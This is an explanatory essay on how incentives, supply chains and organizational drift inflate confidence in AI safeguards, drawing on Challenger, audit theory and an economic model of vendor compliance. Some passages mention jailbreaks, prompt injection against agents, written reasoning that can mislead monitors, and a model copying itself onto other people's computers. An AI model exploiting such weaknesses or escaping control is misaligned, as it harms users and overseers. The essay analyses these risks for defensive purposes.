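# How organizational incentives inflate confidence in AI safety controls

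## What does it mean to be overconfident in an AI safeguard?

An AI safeguard, or safety control, is a technical measure or procedure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. The companies that train AI models (developers) build safeguards into them. The companies that sell products based on those models (vendors, often the same firms) add more. The hospitals, banks and city governments that buy the products depend on both. Most people who depend on a safeguard have not tested it themselves. They trust it because of a sales presentation, a certificate, a published score or a colleague's word. An organization is overconfident when it trusts a safeguard more than the available evidence justifies.

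### What the safeguards do

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, describe the main kinds of safeguard and the weak points of each:

- Refusal training uses human feedback and practice attacks to teach a model to turn down harmful requests. People still get around it with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat the training. One crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.
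- Content filters screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Bengio and colleagues call them "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them.
- Monitoring means looking for signs of trouble in what users do, in the reasoning a model writes down or in its internal activity. Some misuse is hard to spot, and the written reasoning can mislead.
- Human approval puts a person between the system's proposal and the action. The weakness here is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than it deserves.
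- Sandboxing limits what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) can touch. It is effective, but an agent in a sandbox cannot do every job.

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute adds access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out of the system, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other safeguards working.

Whether a safeguard works depends a great deal on who is trying to get past it. Many safeguards stop ordinary misuse, where someone types a harmful request, gets a refusal and gives up. They may be less effective against a patient attacker who rephrases the request or splits it into harmless-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues plot developers' own figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the attack's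 success rate within ten attempts fell over time but stayed relatively high. So "the filter works" can be true for casual users but false for patient attackers, and a short summary is likely to leave out that distinction.

### How belief travels

Belief in a safeguard usually passes along a chain of parties who see different evidence. The developer has its full test results, including the unpublished ones. The vendor has whatever the developer discloses, plus any tests of its own. A certifier, such as an auditor, examines what the vendor shows it. The buyer's staff read the certificate and the sales material, and the buyer's executives read what the staff write. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that, in AI supply chains generally, each party can typically see only the components it manages.

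*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Nearly all the products ran on one of three families of models, and only four came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. A buyer could in principle ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, and that the leading developers do not currently make them available.

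Everyone along the chain also has some reason to pass on good news. As Bengio and colleagues note, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The vendor wants the sale, and the certifier is commonly paid by the firm it examines. The staff who recommended a product have their judgment at stake, and the executives may already have announced it.

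People can become overconfident in a safeguard without anyone lying. Suppose a safeguard has a known limitation, and there is an 80% chance that someone mentions it at each of the four handovers between developer and executive. The executive then hears about the limitation only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but always hears the headline claim, because that is what people repeat.

*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a real chain of this sort at an emergency call center in Ohio. The product was a tool for translating text messages to 911, advertised as covering 55 languages. It was not strictly a safeguard, but confidence in it spread the same way. The software vendor advertised that it used a Microsoft translation service. According to the center's staff, Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data. The vendor had given the staff no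 evaluation data, yet a local news report suggested that residents might soon be able to stop worrying about language in an emergency.

Then two native speakers tried the tool. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text almost exclusively in Latin letters. In Arabic it was supposed to handle only the formal standard variety, which people rarely use in text messages. This was a short trial of one product, with no error rates, so it can show how such a belief forms but not how often. It also shows that knowledge of local conditions gets lost on its way up the chain to the vendor, just as knowledge of the tool gets lost on its way down. The people at the bottom knew how their neighbors actually write, which mattered a great deal and which the vendor had apparently not built for.

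### Calibration

Calibration is the standard for judging a belief. A person is calibrated if, of all the safeguards she calls 90% likely to hold, about 90% do hold. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people rely on machines, uses the word for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Both do damage. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake when they rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits the machines could have brought. A buyer makes the same mistake as those operators if she decides that all AI safeguards are just for show and switches off a filter that was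 stopping most casual abuse.

Lee and See also ask how specific trust is, meaning how well it distinguishes one function of a machine from another. This matters when a product has five safeguards. Someone who says "We trust the product" may be placing the same confidence in a good content filter, a mediocre monitor and an approval step that a tired employee clicks through.

Confidence in a safeguard is inflated when it is stronger than the available evidence supports. A buyer who is 95% sure of a safeguard because of a brochure has inflated confidence even if the safeguard turns out to be excellent. A failure doesn't by itself show that confidence was inflated, because about three in ten safeguards that a buyer carefully rates as 70% likely to work will still fail.

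Moore and Healy show in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for three separate errors. Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is, as when a vendor believes its filter stops 99% of attacks but it stops only 80%. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one is better than others. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90% certain contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

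Moore and Healy also find that people overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones, and they explain this without appealing to vanity. Someone unsure of her score sensibly guesses close to the average she expected. Scores on a hard quiz fall below that average, so her guess is too high, and the reverse happens on an easy quiz. If the same holds for safeguards, people will overrate weak ones and underrate strong ones even when nobody has an incentive to exaggerate. Blaming incentives therefore requires evidence of overconfidence beyond what this effect would produce.

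### A weak safeguard, a misleading claim and a mistaken belief

Scandals tend to involve a weak safeguard, a misleading claim and a mistaken buyer all at once, but each can occur alone. If a developer discloses that its filter fails against determined attackers and a buyer adds human review in response, the safeguard is weak, but the developer has not misled anyone and the buyer is not mistaken. If a vendor advertises an "independent" test that its own employees ran, the claim is misleading even if the safeguard is sound and the buyer ignores the advertisement. A buyer can also be badly mistaken when every statement it received was true. "Supports Nepali," for example, was accurate but incomplete. Court and colleagues attribute the problem to confusion between supporting a language and supporting it well, and they are careful not to accuse anyone of bad faith.

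Weak safeguards, false advertising and overconfidence need different remedies. Better engineering fixes a weak safeguard but doesn't stop false advertising. Punishing false advertising doesn't help a buyer who is overconfident because they drew the wrong conclusion from a true statement.

"Safetywashing" means presenting work or products as safer, or as more relevant to safety, than they are. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the word in a post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with "greenwashing", which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. A commenter remembered hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl may have spread it rather than coined it. In January 2023, *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined it as misleading people into thinking that products are safe or that safety is a big priority for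 a company, and listed a false sense of security among the harms. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, later brought the term into academic research on AI benchmarks.

One reader of the 2023 post objected that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the word could be used to attack anyone who favors a different approach. The post's author agreed. The objection is strong when people dispute whether a line of research counts as safety work, but much weaker when a vendor reports a block rate for a particular filter, because somebody can rerun the test.

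"AI washing" has a similar name but means exaggerating or inventing the use of AI itself. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, gives the example of a firm that relabels a rules-based workflow as AI-powered. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, traces the practice to competitive pressure, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the US Securities and Exchange Commission began enforcement actions against it in 2024. A company can exaggerate its use of AI while describing its safeguards honestly, or the reverse. The two kinds of dishonesty overlap in one of Elsayed's types of AI washing, "trustwashing", such as publishing an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.

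### What a certificate should do to a buyer's confidence

A genuine certificate and correct arithmetic can still lead to a mistaken belief, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all vendors have a sound safeguard and half have a weak one. Certificates go to 95% of the vendors with sound safeguards and 80% of those with weak ones.

Before seeing anything, a buyer should be 50% confident in a vendor. Now the vendor produces the certificate. Out of 1,000 vendors, 475 sound ones hold it and 400 weak ones hold it too, so the chance that this vendor is sound is

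475 / (475 + 400) ≈ 54%.

The certificate is worth four percentage points. Now take a buyer who assumes that certifiers are strict and that only 10% of weak vendors get through. That buyer imagines 475 sound holders and 50 weak ones, and works out

475 / (475 + 50) ≈ 90%.

The gap between 54% and 90% is inflated confidence. It arose without anyone forging the certificate or misreporting the safeguard, because the buyer was wrong about the pass rate among weak vendors. The correct answer depends much more on that rate than on the pass rate among sound vendors. If every sound vendor passed instead of 95%, the correct answer would rise only to about 56%. The pass rate among weak vendors is also the number a buyer is least likely to see, because the certifier doesn't know which of the vendors it passed were weak. If it had known, it would presumably have failed them.

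In this example, a missing certificate is informative. Only 25 sound vendors lack one, compared with 100 weak ones, so confidence that a vendor without a certificate is sound should fall from 50% to 20%. A certificate that nearly everyone obtains can still help screen out the few vendors that fail to get it, but it gives almost no reason to trust those that pass.

A general bias in how people weigh evidence explains part of the inflation. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found in experiments that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence, with the switch at signals that are right about 64% of the time. They also bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. The certificate is well inside the weak range, but if the experiments' estimates apply to it, the buyer's confidence would be about 56% instead of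 54%, still far below 90%. On these numbers, a wrong idea of what the certificate proves matters far more than errors in reasoning from it. The same people who overrate a certificate may also give too little weight to a thorough test.

### Three imperfect yardsticks

In practice, nobody observes a buyer's belief, the evidence behind it and the safeguard's true quality all at once, so researchers must rely on proxies.

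Comparing a vendor's claims with independent retests comes closest to measuring the safeguard itself, but it doesn't show whether anyone believed the claims. A lower score on the retest also doesn't necessarily mean that the original claim was exaggerated. The tester may have used harder attacks, or the safeguard may have become less effective over time. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that was adequate at launch.

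Researchers can compare executives with practitioners, usually by survey. If a company's executives rate its controls much higher than the engineers who run them do, at least one group is miscalibrated, but the survey alone can't establish which. Engineers know more, but they also spend their days looking at failures, and the two groups may have different controls in mind when they answer.

Or they can compare stated confidence with later incidents, which is the only one of these comparisons that tests beliefs against events. If twenty perfectly calibrated buyers are each 95% sure of getting through the year without a serious failure, we should expect one of them to have one anyway, so a single breach is weak evidence of overconfidence. Strong evidence would require a failure rate, and calculating one means knowing about the failures that stayed private and the safeguards that held. Bengio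 and colleagues report that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current practices work.

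## Why do organizations come to believe their own safety measures?

Sociologists have studied cases in which the engineers who ran a safeguard became overconfident in it, even though such engineers usually see its failures first. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, which let hot gas escape. NASA, the US space agency, had been finding damaged O-rings for more than four years.

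### How NASA got used to damaged seals

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the space shuttle's boosters, and the contractor Morton Thiokol built them. Each booster joint had a primary O-ring and a backup, and neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how both organizations responded when it did.

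| Date | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly when engineers had expected it to close | Thiokol judged that this would not cause significant problems |
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | New tests convinced Marshall that the backup ring might not work | NASA reclassified the joint as lacking a dependable backup, then waived its own rule requiring one |
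| February 1984 | Gas eroded two primary rings on one flight | Engineers argued that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone, so NASA accepted some erosion |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings and heat reached a backup | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | Inspectors found a primary ring that had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", and its booster manager waived it for every later flight |
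| January 23, 1986 | The problem remained unsolved | Marshall's tracking staff marked it closed, which managers later called an error |

The ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Engineers replied that the maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and that a leak test at too low a pressure had let a bad ring through, so they raised the test pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested that if the analysis had failed for one type of joint, it was suspect for the other type too. NASA kept its general estimate by treating the failure as a special case.

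The leak test itself did harm, because higher test pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% of flights to 56% after the first increase in pressure and 88% after the second. NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but accepted them because they wanted to be certain that each joint passed, and they came to expect damage as a side effect of a safety test.

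The Commission's report left the impression that managers had knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule. One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first shared that view, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), but her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is now the main challenge to it. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three supposed rule violations and found that all three had followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed record of an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared on charts for parts throughout the shuttle because NASA required engineers to judge the risk that remained after they had done everything they could.

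Vaughan found the same sequence launch after launch. Engineers noticed damage and treated it as a possible danger. They analyzed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and redefined it as an acceptable risk. When the shuttle came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting slightly worse damage the next time. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. The warnings were easy to misread as they arrived. Some were mixed, with damage on one flight and none on the next few. Some were weak, because the cause looked unlikely to recur. The rest came so often that people stopped treating them as warnings.

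If Vaughan's account holds for AI safeguards, a company will raise the failure rate it tolerates to match the rate it observes, and will document every step. For example, a team might promise to release a model only if fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, then measure 3%. It might find that most of the successful attacks used one odd trick, patch that trick, and accept 3% as normal.

Vaughan may overstate how far everyone agreed. She says even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, had accepted the risk until the night before it. She reads the word "catastrophe" in his 1985 memo as routine vocabulary, since NASA put over 700 parts in the same failure category. But Boisjoly also wrote in the memo of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as bureaucratic language. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, told colleagues that the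 company should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals. The Presidential Commission heard that he had raised this, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." An organization can apparently keep a belief after some of its best-informed members have abandoned it.

### Production pressure and structural secrecy

In Vaughan's account, production pressure leads people to treat compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary professional work, and rarely takes the form of an order to cut corners. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget, and its leaders sped up the launch schedule to secure future funding. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a parachute failure sank an expensive reusable booster, while eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". AI companies may likewise be quick to fix a filter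 that mistakenly blocks paying customers, and slower to fix one that lets through attacks that have not yet cost anyone money.

Vaughan's other explanation is structural secrecy, in which information gets lost between specialized units even though nobody is hiding it. NASA reviewed each launch in four tiers. At the lowest, engineers argued for a day over thick packets of charts. By the top tier, the packet had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the contradictory data was no longer included.

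Evidence about temperature was omitted in a similar way. In 1985 Thiokol tested how well O-ring rubber springs back when a joint opens. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. Thiokol's presentation to Marshall that September covered the rings' resilience but not temperature. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged seals. They saw no pattern because they had left out the flights without damage, although those numbers were also available. Across all the flights, seals were damaged on 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

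Independent safety staff should have caught this. The shuttle program's manager told the Presidential Commission that safety staff had analyzed trends inadequately and had taken no part in critical discussions. In a chapter of *NASA Cultures* (2006), part of a NASA history volume, Vaughan adds that they depended on the project engineers for information and on NASA for their budget. NASA set up a new safety office after the accident, but the office's local branches still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check.

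An AI company's test report can describe a limitation that the slides for its board leave out, much as a limitation can get lost between developer and buyer. Similarly, the team that tests a filter in twelve languages might not know that the sales team has promised customers forty. Protecting whistleblowers would not help much here, because nobody knows that they have anything to reveal.

### Ceremony, comfort and fantasy

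Vaughan explains how people who work on a safeguard come to trust it. Other sociologists have asked why organizations keep safety measures that nobody has shown to work, and why outsiders find them convincing.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that much of an organization's formal structure is ceremonial. Organizations create departments, job titles and written policies because the public, funders and regulators expect them, and meeting those expectations makes it easier to gain support. When the structure gets in the way of daily work, organizations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In schools, the standard example, administrators check teachers' credentials closely but their teaching much less. People maintain this separation by assuming good faith and not inspecting too closely.

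If this theory is right, AI companies with similar customers will set up similar ethics boards and risk frameworks even if their products pose very different dangers, and having a board will be a poor indicator of whether a company's safeguards work. Similarity alone wouldn't confirm the theory, because companies also copy things that are useful. Testing it would also require comparing the structures with how well the safeguards perform.

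Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. The quality of medical care is hard to judge directly, so auditors tend to examine the hospital's system for controlling quality. Readers of the audit feel reassured that somebody has looked, and Power argues that this comfort is a large part of what an audit produces. An AI auditor might likewise confirm that a vendor has a procedure for practice attacks and keeps signed records of them, and a reader might conclude that the attacks failed. Such an audit has some value, since a vendor with no testing procedure is unlikely to know how good its safeguards are, but it does not show whether the safeguards work.

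Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) is about plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage, such as an enormous oil spill in Alaska or the aftermath of a nuclear war. Clarke calls them "fantasy documents". The planners had almost no relevant experience, so they relied on events that seemed similar, for instance by treating a huge spill as a larger version of a small one. The plans reassured the public and regulators that the danger was under control, but the planners were not necessarily lying. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the cleanup went nothing like the plan.

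An AI developer's plan for regaining control of a model that has copied itself onto other people's computers could easily be a fantasy document. The company might never have rehearsed it, and might have adapted its phone numbers and response times from a plan for ordinary server outages. Planning for something unprecedented is sensible, but counting the plan as an existing safeguard is a mistake.

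In *Working Law* (2016), Lauren Edelman argues that US civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as good practice. Employers thereby helped set the legal standard for their own conduct, because over several decades judges increasingly treated the existence of these procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

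The same thing could happen under AI laws that require "reasonable" or "appropriate" safeguards. If courts judge what is reasonable by what large developers usually do, those developers can cite a court's approval as outside confirmation of a standard they helped set.

### Normalization of deviance and AI agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay applying normalization of deviance to AI agents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), a short response by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes its central argument. Rehberger argues that language models don't follow instructions consistently, especially under prompt injection, yet companies let their output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax and in some cases stop having a person check. Rehberger says they "confuse the absence of a successful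 attack with the presence of robust security". Willison had also long worried that nobody would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

Rehberger's description is plausible, but the passages Willison quotes contain no figures on how many companies have dropped human checks or how quickly. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard worried that people will watch AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Some reduction in checking would be a sensible use of their time, but it becomes an error when checking falls faster than the risk does.

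Rehberger and Willison also use a looser idea than Vaughan's. Willison summarizes it as organizations getting away with ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards until the habit becomes part of their culture. Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (2016), similarly wrote of "flagrant violations of procedure" that become normal even though everyone involved knows better. A commenter objected that Vaughan had described almost the opposite. The commenter was right, because NASA's engineers followed procedure and did not know better.

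The difference affects whether an auditor can detect the problem. An auditor who compares policy with practice can catch an employee switching off a required approval step. But if a committee reviews the data and formally decides that the step is no longer necessary, the auditor will find the paperwork in order.

### When a clean record misleads

A year without incidents is evidence that a safeguard works, just as NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger were evidence that the shuttle was safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a bad safeguard would be to go a year without an incident that anybody noticed. A shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each launch would still get through 24 launches more than a third of the time.

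Organizations make a mistake when they rely on their safety record but count only final outcomes. NASA's shuttle flights before Challenger all ended safely, but many of them came back with partial failures. An AI company makes the same mistake if it counts harm to customers but ignores attacks that got past the filter and failed for an unrelated reason.

A clean record is also much weaker evidence when conditions change. Challenger's O-rings were at 31°F on its final launch, while the coldest on any earlier launch had been at 53°F. Similarly, a year of summarizing emails without trouble is little evidence of how an agent will behave once it can also send payments. Attackers make this worse because, unlike cold weather, they look for weaknesses. A company may have a clean record only because its agent hasn't yet been worth attacking.

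The people who record safety incidents sometimes have a reason to leave them out. Cristina Banks, of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out at the National Academies workshop that rewarding workers for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. Similarly, a bonus for a quarter without safety incidents could reduce the number of incidents reported at an AI company even if its safeguards were no better.

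### Hindsight, and organizations that stay alert

Anyone who studies a disaster already knows which warnings mattered. Vaughan argues that the Presidential Commission let this hindsight distort its evidence on the Challenger launch. Fifteen working engineers joined the conference call the night before the launch, and the Commission took testimony from the seven who had opposed launching but from none of those in favor.

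The same criticism applies in part to Vaughan, who chose to study a decision because it had ended in disaster. Organizations accept many small anomalies that never hurt anyone, and without counting those, nobody can say how often accepting an anomaly is a mistake. NASA also delayed launches for dangers it recognized. It had postponed Challenger's last flight three times, and the engineers who opposed that launch had earlier won a two-month delay to another. Vaughan reduced the problem by working through the decisions in order, as the participants had met them, but that does not provide a comparison with the anomalies that caused no harm.

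The loss of the shuttle Columbia came closer to testing the theory. Vaughan had predicted another accident at the end of her 1996 book, and in 2003 Columbia broke up during its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) reports that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly classed it as an acceptable risk. "We were comfortable with it," the program's manager said. Vaughan's prediction was not very bold, since NASA had already lost a shuttle on the program's 25th flight. The similar path to the accident is better evidence for the theory, but Vaughan was not a neutral judge of the similarity, because she joined the investigators' staff and largely wrote the chapter of their report that draws the parallel.

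Some organizations, which researchers call "high-reliability organizations", do dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. The political scientist Todd La Porte, whose findings are summarized in *NASA Cultures*, attributes their success to technical skill, strict quality checks, backup systems, decentralized decisions and an unusual willingness to reward people who report errors. Outside watchers, such as congressional committees, help keep them reliable. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, a system that mostly gets things right, which she describes as her "negative case" (Vaughan 2024).

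So organizations don't inevitably drift into complacency. But this research has a selection problem too, since researchers picked organizations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found a series of alarming near misses in the US nuclear weapons program, which had looked very reliable from outside. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Air traffic controllers repeat similar tasks many times a day and soon learn whether they got them right, while AI developers replace their models every few months and may never learn about misuse that their monitoring missed.

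### What could be checked inside AI companies

Someone with access to a company's internal documents could test most of these predictions. To look for normalization, a researcher could compare the maximum failure rate the company set before each test with the rate it accepted afterwards. If the limits tightened about as often as they loosened, that would be evidence against Vaughan's account. A loosened limit does not necessarily indicate normalization if the company had added another safeguard in the meantime, so the researcher would have to record those changes too.

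Structural secrecy should also be detectable in an organization's documents. The researcher could pick twenty limitations from the engineers' test reports and count how many appear in the release memo and then in the board's papers. The researcher would need to do the same with favorable findings, because all summaries leave things out. If limitations were dropped more often than favorable findings, that would suggest structural secrecy.

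Minutes of release meetings could show whether staff must prove a model safe to release it or prove it unsafe to stop it. According to Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures*, before both shuttle accidents managers asked worried engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. An unannounced drill can show whether a company's emergency plan would work or is a fantasy document.

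A confidential survey could help show whether Vaughan's theory or Meyer and Rowan's better fits a given company. If normalization explains the confidence, the engineers closest to a safeguard should be about as confident in it as their executives, and both groups should be more confident than independent tests justify. If the safeguard is mainly ceremonial, the engineers should know that it does little, and confidence should be concentrated among executives and customers. Training engineers to notice gradual drift might help in the first kind of company but would achieve little in the second, where they already know the safeguard does little.

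## When does it pay a vendor to look safe instead of being safe?

Economists usually assume that a vendor knows exactly how good its safeguards are and spends money on them only as long as doing so is profitable. Such a vendor will prefer looking safe to being safe when buyers and regulators reward something visible, such as a certificate, and cannot easily tell how well the safeguards work.

### Hidden quality and visible good conduct

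*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to buyers. Every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides, but buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so all cars sell at one price. If that price is $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is again worth less to buyers than the price. This repeats until nobody trades.

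If buyers can't tell an AI vendor's sound filter from a weak one, the vendor can't charge more for it, and much of the benefit goes to the reputation of AI vendors in general.

Akerlof's buyers, though, know the average quality and refuse to overpay, so the market fails from too little trust rather than overconfidence. Since many AI products do sell, buyers either have some way of judging them or underestimate how many are lemons. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found that the 330 participants in its experiment tended to underestimate the number of lemons when bad systems were common.

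Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licenses as remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. A brand name works partly because customers can stop buying once they discover that a product is bad. That discovery comes soon for the owner of a defective car, but a company may never learn which attacks its AI safety filter missed.

Bénabou and Tirole (2010), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, attribute responsible behavior to a mix of genuine concern, material reward and the wish to look good. People who want to look good have a reason to favor good deeds that others can see. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, apply this to AI, arguing that if buyers and regulators judge vendors by their documents and standard test scores, vendors can supply those without reducing harm much.

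Spending on appearances doesn't always reduce spending on real improvements. *Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing* (Wu, Zhang and Xie, 2020) models a market in which customers see only some of what a company does for society. A company that cares only about profit invests in the visible part to pass for a responsible one. Customers make worse choices as a result, but total spending on good works goes up.

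### Burnat and Davidson's model

The model has two players, a vendor and a buyer. The regulator appears only as a set of fixed rules. Play goes as follows:

1. The vendor chooses its auditability, t, and its mitigation, e. Auditability is how easy the vendor makes it for others to gather evidence about the product, for example through documents and access for testers. Mitigation is whatever actually makes harm less likely, including safeguards that work.
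2. The buyer sees both t and e, decides whether to adopt the product, and then chooses how closely to monitor it, m.
3. Harm either occurs or doesn't. If usable evidence comes to light, the regulator can penalize the vendor.

Without any mitigation, the probability of harm is θ. Mitigation lowers it to q = θ − e, with a minimum of zero. The probability that usable evidence appears is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring help to reveal it. The vendor's payoff is

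aB − kₜt²/2 − kₑe²/2 − λFq(p + Δ)

- a is 1 if the buyer adopts the product and 0 if not, and B is what the vendor gains from adoption.
- kₜ and kₑ set the costs of auditability and mitigation. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.
- λF is the scale of the penalty when there is evidence.
- Δ is additional exposure to penalties from independent audits that the vendor can't block.

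The buyer's payoff is

a[V − I − kₘm²/2 − κq(1 − δp/(1 + s))]

- V is the value of the product to the buyer, and I is the cost of building it into the buyer's systems.
- kₘ sets the cost of monitoring.
- κ is how much the buyer loses if harm occurs.
- δ is the share of that loss the buyer could recover with evidence if switching vendors were free.
- s is the cost of switching. A high s, or "lock-in", reduces what the buyer can recover, because a threat to leave is no longer credible.

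### Why the vendor stops at the minimum

Burnat and Davidson assume that the buyer adopts the product if its auditability reaches a required level, t̄, which a procurement rule or certificate might set. Below t̄ the vendor makes no sale. Above t̄, additional openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely but brings in no more business. The buyer monitors a more open vendor slightly less, but not by enough to cancel the increased risk of a penalty, so the vendor chooses exactly t̄.

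This result depends mostly on the assumption that the buyer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done but ignores it when deciding whether to buy. If even a few buyers paid more for better mitigation, the vendor would have a commercial reason to provide it. The assumption fits a tender in which products pass or fail a checklist, but it fits less well when a bank's own engineers try out three rival products before choosing.

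The vendor's choice of mitigation depends on the penalties it expects. Reducing the probability of harm saves the vendor some of those penalties. It also makes the buyer less worried and so less watchful, which lowers the vendor's risk further. Taking both effects into account, the vendor chooses

e = (λF/kₑ) × [1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm)/(1 + βm) + Δ]

or e = θ if the formula gives more than that, since harm is then already zero. The more the buyer monitors, the more the vendor mitigates.

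The buyer monitors until a little more effort would cost as much as the additional loss it could expect to recover. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around one vendor's model can complain if it discovers that the filter leaks, but both sides know that leaving would take years. Looking for leaks is therefore worth less to the hospital, so it looks less. The regulator then receives less evidence, so the vendor expects fewer penalties and spends less on mitigation. The quality of the vendor's paperwork stays the same because t̄ hasn't changed.

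Burnat and Davidson call this outcome proxy compliance. The vendor exactly meets the visible requirement while mitigating less than would be best for society.

### A numerical example

In their example, Burnat and Davidson set θ to 0.6, t̄ to 0.2, and every other parameter that affects the result, except s and Δ, to 1. With these values, society does best when the harm is eliminated entirely, which takes mitigation of 0.6.

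| Setting | Switching cost, s | Independent audit, Δ | Monitoring, m | Mitigation, e | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Burnat and Davidson's numbers are illustrative and not estimated from data, so they are no reason to expect easier switching to cut real harm by 27%. The example still helps show which parts of the model matter most.

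Easier switching has a limited effect. Even if switching were free (s = 0), expected harm in the model would still be about 0.21, because monitoring costs the buyer money and recovers only part of the loss.

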